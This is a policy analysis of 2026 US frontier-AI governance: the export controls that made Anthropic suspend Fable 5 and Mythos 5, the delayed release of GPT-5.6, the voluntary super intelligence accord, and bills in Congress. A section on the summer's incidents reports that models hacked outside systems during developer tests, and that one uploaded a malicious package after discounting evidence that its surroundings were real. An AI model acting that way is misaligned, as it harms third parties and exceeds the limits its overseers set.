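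In June, the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on models while officials implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Officials finished the framework by August 1, but three months later CAISI was still not publishing. Members of Congress who wanted to write a testing law therefore had neither the existing review's rules nor recent reports from the government's testers to work from.

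## Export controls on Anthropic and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement for new AI models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence for two of its models. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers, and the general public could not use either again for almost three weeks. During that time, OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Critics on the left and the right described the result as de facto licensing, concluding that developers now need the government's consent to release a model although no law requires it.

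### From launch to withdrawal and back

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend software. Before the launch, US officials, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

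Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

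| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| June 12 | Receives the letter and disables both models for everyone | |
| June 25 | | News breaks that the White House wants a limited release of GPT-5.6 |
| June 26 | May again offer Mythos 5 to organisations on a government list | Opens GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | |
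| July 1 | Restores Fable 5 worldwide | |
| July 7 | | A source tells Axios that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 |
| July 9 | | Releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

In his June 26 letter, Lutnick allowed the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He kept the restrictions on Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order makes sense if officials cared more about who used the model than about which version they used.

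Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that, as conditions for lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security weaknesses and repair them, and to contribute to standards for later models.

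Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) commits the company to giving officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The company will also tell officials quickly about serious misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. It had trained a new filter that in over 99% of cases blocked the method Amazon had reported, but the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

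### How the law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce require licences for exports of civilian products and technology that could also have military uses. In 2024, Bullock et al. had listed the regulations under it among the existing powers that might help the government oversee frontier models. The department applied them to Anthropic in four steps:

1. It treated the two models as items that the export rules cover. Those rules cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something, as well as physical goods.
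2. It sent what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Export rules usually apply to everyone and are public, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also privately inform one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The duty begins at once, with no public comment.
3. It cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.
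4. It counted access by a foreign national as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country.

The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters normally concern particular buyers and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

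Americans lost access too because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The letter left US citizens and permanent residents free to use the models, but it counted a French engineer in Boston on a temporary visa as a foreign national, just like one in Paris. Anthropic therefore shut the models down for everyone. A company that already verified its customers' citizenship or residency status at sign-up could have kept its American users.

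### Whether using a model is an export

The fourth step also has the weakest legal basis. When someone uses Fable 5, Anthropic's computers run the model and send back an answer, so the user never receives the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the bureau's website, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the export rules. That suggests many members thought the existing law did not cover it, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt.

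*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal framework at least plausible on its face and suggested how the government might defend it. If a model's answers contain information needed to build or use controlled hacking tools, the answers themselves could count as technology, and the company plainly sends them to users. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items those answers would help someone make.

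Commerce could also argue that enough access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a rival can collect the model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of this practice, known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares it to the older practice of reverse engineering software. The deemed export rule excludes finished programs in machine-readable form, even though an engineer can, with enough effort, work back from them to the source code. If that possibility does not make releasing a program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

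The letter's scope is also a problem, because the licence requirement covered every foreign person in the world, while one of the two powers it cited concerns military intelligence services in a few countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. A ban limited to the listed countries would have been easier to defend.

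The model weights would have been the simplest thing to control, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never have the weights, so an order controlling them would have mainly affected the company's foreign researchers, including people it might need to fix the safeguards.

The letter covered one company and two models, so it does not disprove Mark and Scher's view that no agency can restrict frontier releases in general.

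### What review a company can seek

A company that receives such a letter can apply for the licence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review applications alongside Commerce, but Commerce can send the letter without their approval. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, confirmed at a House hearing in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

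Commerce's regulations also allow an appeal to the under secretary. Kessler, who held that post, would have been reviewing a letter signed by his superior.

Export controls are harder to challenge in court than most agencies' decisions. The 2018 Act exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. A company must instead argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little to block.

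Anthropic complied and negotiated, which was almost certainly faster than any of the formal routes. Speed mattered because the company was preparing to sell shares and its main product was offline. But a settlement leaves the legal question open, and Commerce can use the same legal interpretation again.

Members of Congress from both parties criticised the process. House members' June 18 *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) called it "a significant new application" of export powers. At Kessler's hearing, Democrat Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national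 security.

### OpenAI's limited preview

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source told the outlet that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

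OpenAI thought the model less dangerous than that comparison suggests. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the most powerful version, Sol, found flaws in two web browsers, along with some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. That put it below the highest risk level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI nevertheless opened the preview on June 26 only to selected organisations, and told the government who they were. It argued that the arrangement should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems.

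CAISI then tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model, and the company announced that night that it would launch two days later. A White House official denied the source's claim, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies".

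OpenAI, by contrast, had spoken of a green light from government leaders, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). Altman did not identify the changes he said the company had made during the talks. He supported government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly.

The public waited 13 days longer for GPT-5.6 than OpenAI had planned. That is a modest delay for a safety review, but OpenAI could not have known on June 26 how long it would last.

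### The national security defence

David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar, gave the administration's side of the Anthropic dispute. He said a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown officials that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in a way that made the model a working cyber weapon. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five other companies had found the same kind of weakness.

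If the danger was as serious as Sacks described, there was a good case for acting that evening. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, and an ordinary agency rule takes months. There was also a reason for secrecy, because a detailed public explanation could have helped others repeat the method.

Anthropic disputed the danger. It ran the same tasks on several weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If so, a Chinese intelligence service could already get everything the ban withheld by using a domestic model. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of its tests, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that every model, like all software,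 will have flaws that need patching, and that this flaw was not a national security crisis.

Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler testified that assessing such risks was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached that view only after June 12, but it is still hard to reconcile with a further 18 days of restrictions. The evidence supports a short precautionary halt much better than a worldwide ban that continued after testers had compared Fable 5 with other models.

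### The Pentagon dispute and the charge of retaliation

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court when the letter arrived. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use. The label is meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

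Courts have since divided over the designation. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, from November 2026. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

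Neither court was ruling on the export controls, but the California decision makes suspicion reasonable, because a judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for its views a few months before the letter. The timing also looks bad. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, notes that Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models two days before the letter. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

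The best evidence that officials were not trying to damage Anthropic is their treatment of OpenAI. OpenAI had a Pentagon contract and much better relations with the White House, yet officials restricted its next model within two weeks. They also lifted the controls on Anthropic after it strengthened its safeguards, which they would have had little reason to do if they had wanted to hurt the company. And the complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

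OpenAI still received gentler treatment. Officials asked it to delay its model before launch, but threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties after launch. Part of that difference comes from timing, since officials could not ask Anthropic to delay a model that was already public. The public record does not show that officials invented the security concern to punish Anthropic, but it leaves open whether they would have kept talking through the weekend if they had been on better terms with the company.

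### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, argued on June 26 that the supposedly voluntary order had created an involuntary system of preapproval. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress later made the fullest version of the argument. He conceded that no single step had created a licensing regime, and contended that the steps amounted to one together. The reasoning runs as follows:

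1. The government can force a frontier model off the market at once.
2. Officials will use that power against a developer that refuses their requests.
3. Developers know this, so they hold back new models until officials are satisfied.
4. A developer therefore needs the government's consent in practice, whatever the law requires.

The first premise was true in June, but the power has limits. It applies to foreign access, so a developer that could verify its users might keep selling to Americans. It would also be useless against a model whose weights were already public. And a court might reject the department's reading of "export", especially since the Supreme Court read another trade statute narrowly in the tariff case. These limits would not reassure a company that has foreign staff, sells worldwide and would have to wait months for a ruling.

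The evidence for the second premise is one disputed case and one remark. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. The head of the export control bureau thus told Congress that refusing a voluntary review could have legal consequences. His answer is much stronger evidence for the premise than what critics infer from the timing.

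OpenAI's behaviour supports the third premise, though less clearly. Conner is certain that the company took note of what happened to Anthropic. But according to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of a similar letter cannot explain all of its cooperation. Still, OpenAI wrote that it accepted the limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it did not feel free to launch whenever it liked.

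The White House relies on the order's disclaimer to answer critics. Conner calls the June 12 letter a "stark contradiction" of that clause. It was one politically but not legally, because Commerce acted under a different law. That also makes the disclaimer a poor answer, since it cannot show that developers are free to ignore officials who hold other powers.

Anthropic's settlement supports the same conclusion. Anthropic promised the kind of early access that is voluntary under the June order while an export ban was keeping its main product offline. The promise partly continued its nearly two years of work with government testers, but Anthropic was much less free to refuse this time.

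The argument therefore holds for the summer of 2026, when two leading developers in practice had to satisfy officials before the public could use their best models. But the word "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it was. A licence normally comes with published criteria, a deadline, a written decision and a right of appeal, and its holder can rely on it. Transformer called the June episode the "worst version" of a licensing regime because it lacked any such structure. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico, reported that some in the technology industry were soon yearning for Biden-style regulation.

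Neither company had objected to government review as such. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute, and OpenAI wanted a repeatable process. The administration's defenders can fairly say that the models existed before the kind of scheme both companies were asking for. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that the administration's improvisation also undercut efforts at global governance.

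### The releases since July

Both companies have released stronger models since then, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models in September. On November 9, Anthropic announced two more in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.2 is available to cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that apply. OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. There is no public sign that the government ordered any of these models off the market or delayed their general release.

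This is consistent with June having been an emergency and developers being free again, but also with a working licensing system, in which companies would submit their models early, fix what officials disliked and launch on schedule. A developer that openly declined the review and released a leading model anyway would be better evidence of freedom, but no such case is known. The White House's September request to withhold new models from British testers shows that officials were still influencing who could see a model and when, again without a published legal basis.

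In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the administration's unpublished framework covers, who has been allowed to see it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The first question matters most for the licensing debate, because a developer that cannot tell whether its model is covered has good reason to consult officials before every major release, including those the officials would never have asked to review.

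## The September 2026 White House accord with AI companies

The administration kept its testing framework secret, but on September 29, 2026, it published the much shorter White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord, a voluntary pledge to control and audit frontier models. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

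### The summer's hacking incidents

Between July and September, developers disclosed a series of cases in which their models had broken into outside systems. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Meta reported an incident and Anthropic reported four, which it examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Anthropic's testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Four of the six companies that signed the accord had therefore had such an incident.

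The damage in these cases happened during the developers' own tests, not through misuse by customers. The June order's pre-release review was not designed to supervise those tests.

The public was already uneasy about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that local opposition to data centres was a problem for Republicans before the midterm elections on November 3. Some pressure came from the industry. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the summit followed suggestions from technology executives that they should slow frontier development or risk losing control.

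On the morning of the signing, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI, and the vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. People who run or invest in AI companies ranked among the top individual donors of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. The administration had opposed new AI rules all along, so the donations do not prove that anyone bought the accord's terms.

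The accord addressed safety but not the pace of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

### Four layers of controls

The document has one page of terms and one of signatures. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to set up four layers of controls and audits:

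1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
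4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The text says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The promise about unintended hacking addresses the summer's incidents most directly. It concerns models that attack real targets without being asked to, whereas most cybersecurity safeguards are meant to stop criminals from using a model. It also applies during training, so it plausibly covers the kind of accident that may fall under the EU AI Act's research exemption.

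The accord's overall design resembles the way large companies check their accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies listed on US stock exchanges need an audit committee of independent directors, and an outside firm audits their books. The law also created a public board to inspect the auditors and made it a crime, punishable by prison, for an executive to knowingly certify false accounts. The accord includes similar committees and audits, but it has no equivalent board or penalties.

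The accord also leaves the details to the companies. The terms do not define a frontier model, set a deadline for the four layers, or specify how much access an auditor must get. Each company chooses its own auditor and does not have to publish the findings. A board committee's independence also depends on who elects the board. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so directors who tried to stop a launch could lose their seats.

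### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He seems to have meant that the signatories would keep to it out of concern for their honour and reputation, not because a court could force them to. He also called it "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection". The comparison to a constitution is poor, because courts can enforce a constitution against the people who govern under it. Trump's signature adds no legal force, since the accord orders no agency to act and rests on no statute that binds companies.

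The companies' staff, their directors and the auditors they hire are responsible for compliance. No government body has a role in the four layers, not even the Commerce Department's institute, which already tests several of the signatories' models.

The accord sets no penalty for a breach. House Speaker Mike Johnson referred to "consequences" for companies that fall short, but Gold and Talcott (2026) found in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the pact left enforcement questions open. Johnson's remark is a political warning unless Congress passes a law that creates consequences.

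A broken promise could still have legal effects under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, and it has done so when companies broke their published privacy policies. A state attorney general could make a similar claim under consumer protection law. Either would have to prove that the promise was false, which is hard when the promise is to have "robust" controls. It would be easier if a company had appointed no outside auditor.

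Officials could also pressure a signatory with unrelated powers, as the Commerce Department had done to Anthropic in June. Companies may fear this more than the accord itself, but it gives them no idea which breach would provoke a response.

Critics objected to relying on conscience. A Newsweek commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), argued that AI cannot conceive of morality and that morality is perhaps the last word anyone would associate with corporate boardrooms. The accord binds executives, not models, so the objection about AI does not apply. The objection about boardrooms is stronger, because directors have legal duties to shareholders and the accord gives them no legal duties to the public.

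### Compared with the 2023 commitments and the Paris Call

Four of the accord's six signatories had signed the White House commitments of July 2023, and a fifth, Nvidia, had joined those commitments in September 2023. The sixth, xAI, had not signed them. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord.

| Promise in the 2026 accord | Closest promise in 2023 | What outsiders can check |
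|---|---|---|
| Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and deployment | Red-team new models before release | Only what the company publishes |
| Keep models from hacking in unintended ways | Test models for hacking ability and self-copying | Incidents that a victim or the company reveals |
| Have an internal team audit the controls | None | Very little |
| Hire an independent auditor or evaluator | Let independent experts do part of the testing | Whether the company names an auditor |
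| Give a board committee oversight | None | Whether the committee exists and who sits on it |
| Meet to update standards | Share information about risks with each other and with governments | Any standards that the companies publish |

The accord's main advance is the move from testing models to auditing the companies that build them. A red team can show that a model can break into a network, but the summer's incidents also involved badly configured test environments, which an audit of controls is more likely to find. The board committee is new as a shared promise, but one signatory, OpenAI, had already announced in September 2024 that an independent committee of its board would oversee safety and could delay a release.

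In other respects the companies promised less than they had in 2023. The accord omits their earlier commitments to publish a report on each significant new model, protect model weights, reward outsiders who found flaws and tell governments about risks. Dropping the publication commitment matters most, because publication let outsiders judge whether the companies kept some of the others.

The accord also shares a weakness with the 2023 commitments, which O'Brien and Miller noted in their Associated Press coverage called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The accord requires an auditor but still does not settle who qualifies as one.

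Four of the accord's signatories had already committed to outside testing by accepting the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. The accord's audit promise therefore adds most to the commitments of Meta, which refused to sign the code.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate", a weaker commitment than the accord's on audits. But they also promise to share alerts about serious incidents, which the accord does not require. An alert could help another developer find the same fault in its own test environment before a model exploits it. Like the accord, the Paris Call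 sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign in Paris. The American absence is consistent with what Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the UN Security Council on September 23. He argued that governments should avoid creating new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

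### "Super intelligence" as the official term

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He had proposed the change at the UN General Assembly a week earlier because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

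The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants. It does not change any company's duties. For now, "super intelligence" has the legal meaning that a federal statute already gave "artificial intelligence": a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, the new term better captures the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities.

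That definition covers a program that recommends films. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. If an agency or legislator later wants a rule for such systems alone, "superintelligence" will already mean every kind of AI. Wiley also warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

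The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition to Congress, including any change to the existing statutory definition. This is the only part of the order that could lead to a change in the law.

### The ten-person board and the Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He did not say who might sit on it, but said he would soon name a new official to lead White House AI policy. Such a board could have provided the outside check that the accord lacks. But without a statute, a president cannot give a new board power to inspect or fine companies. A purely advisory board with outside members would normally fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires balanced membership and, as a rule, open meetings.

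Five days later, on October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). It will coordinate the federal government's dealings with consumers, public-interest groups, technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to The News International's *‘Super Intelligence Force’* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments* adds religious groups to the list. Coordination could help if agencies are sending companies conflicting requests, but it differs from the policing Trump described on September 29.

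Neither body would learn much without being told promptly what goes wrong, and the companies did not promise in the accord to report incidents to the government. Axios described a demand for incident reports in October. Neither the accord nor Executive Order 14434 would give such a demand legal force. The Defense Production Act, which supported the reporting duty in Biden's order, might do so if the government could connect the incidents to national defence needs. That should be possible for models that break into computer networks.

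### Whether companies can police themselves

Speed is the best argument for a voluntary pact. The companies signed the accord less than three weeks after Anthropic disclosed the last of its four incidents, while a significant federal rule can take most of a year. They can also revise their standards at the next meeting. In addition, they know more than any agency about how their test environments fail.

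Companies sometimes restrain themselves even when it hurts their business. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, though no law required it to and rivals were close behind. Much of what the public knows about the summer's incidents also comes from the developers' own accounts. Pledges can also outlast official rules, as the 2023 commitments did.

AI companies have a mixed record of keeping such promises. When Wang, Huang and colleagues studied the companies that signed the 2023 commitments, they found public evidence for only about half of what they looked for. Most of the accord's promises concern internal controls, which outsiders rarely see, so a similar study of the accord would probably find even less evidence.

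The Seoul commitments of 2024 had similarly uneven results. Companies published safety frameworks, which were visible and took fairly little effort. Access for outside testers was less secure, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the British institute access.

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the incidents happened even though people at OpenAI had seen the danger and a board committee could delay releases. The accord would add an outside auditor, who may be harder to ignore than an employee, but the company can replace the auditor.

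This does not prove that competition caused the failure, because executives also ignore warnings in industries with few rivals. But Altman treated financial pressure as a risk. He said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", even as the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic was preparing its own share sale and warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

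The accord contains no promises to delay a product, which are the promises companies are most likely to break under competitive pressure. It does not require a company to postpone a launch when an auditor finds a fault, or to slow development, which some executives had suggested before the summit. A joint promise to slow down would have raised antitrust questions, since competitors generally may not agree to limit what they produce. Basu reports that Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing down, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

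A shared pledge can reduce competitive pressure if each company believes its rivals are keeping it, because none of them would then lose its place in the market by being cautious. The companies need evidence for that belief, and publishing the auditors' main findings would provide some. They could agree to publication at one of their regular meetings without waiting for Congress.

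## Bills in Congress and what companies ask for

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI. Members had proposed mandatory audits, powers to suspend a dangerous model, and a way for developers that object to go to court. Together, these proposals would have given much of what the executive did that year a basis in statute. But the parties disagreed over state laws, the president opposed new rules, and the November elections left little time for votes.

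### Early bills on the institute and on testing

Members of both parties have tried since 2024 to write the Commerce Department's testing institute into law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act in July 2024, and a House committee approved a similar bill from Republican Jay Obernolte that September. Under both bills, the institute would test models by agreement and have no power over companies. In October, more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to write the institute into law by the end of the year.

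Neither chamber voted on the bills, and they lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. By then, Republicans had won the White House and both chambers. They probably had little interest in making the institute permanent, since it was created alongside an order their president had promised to repeal.

The Senate bill later reappeared as part of a larger draft. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would establish CAISI by statute, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. That would make the institute harder to abolish but do little for the director's independence, since an official who appoints someone can normally dismiss them too.

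Other senators wanted testing to be compulsory. In December 2024, Republican Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed an AI Safety Review Office. The office would test frontier models for extreme risks before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. Romney was about to retire and, according to Office of Sen. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, offered the bill as a starting point for the next Congress and the incoming administration.

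Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal took up the idea in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department before deployment and would penalize those who refused. The department would test whether the systems could be used as weapons or escape control (MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). It runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has staff and secure facilities for such tests, but giving it this role would bypass the institute at Commerce.

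Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) presented the bill as a scheme for approving models. The bill's statement of purposes, reproduced by Congress.wiki, describes a more modest programme to give Congress test data on which to base later rules.

### Failed attempts to override state laws

Republican leaders put more effort into stopping state rules than into writing federal ones. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a Future of Privacy Forum analysis, the moratorium would have covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to deploy. Negotiators shortened the ban to five years, but the compromise collapsed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the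 ban, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

Preemption was less unpopular than the vote suggests. Once the compromise had failed, senators who favoured a ban on state rules had no reason to publicly support a measure that was bound to lose, and even Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it. Many opponents objected to removing state rules without a federal replacement, which is different from opposing any national standard.

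House leaders next considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, to which Congress often adds unrelated measures because it passes one every year. They gave up in early December 2025, days before Trump signed his order against state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House published legislative recommendations in which it again asked Congress to override state regulation of AI development. It also advised against creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI, so a bill that followed the recommendations closely would have replaced the frontier laws in California and New York with very little federal regulation.

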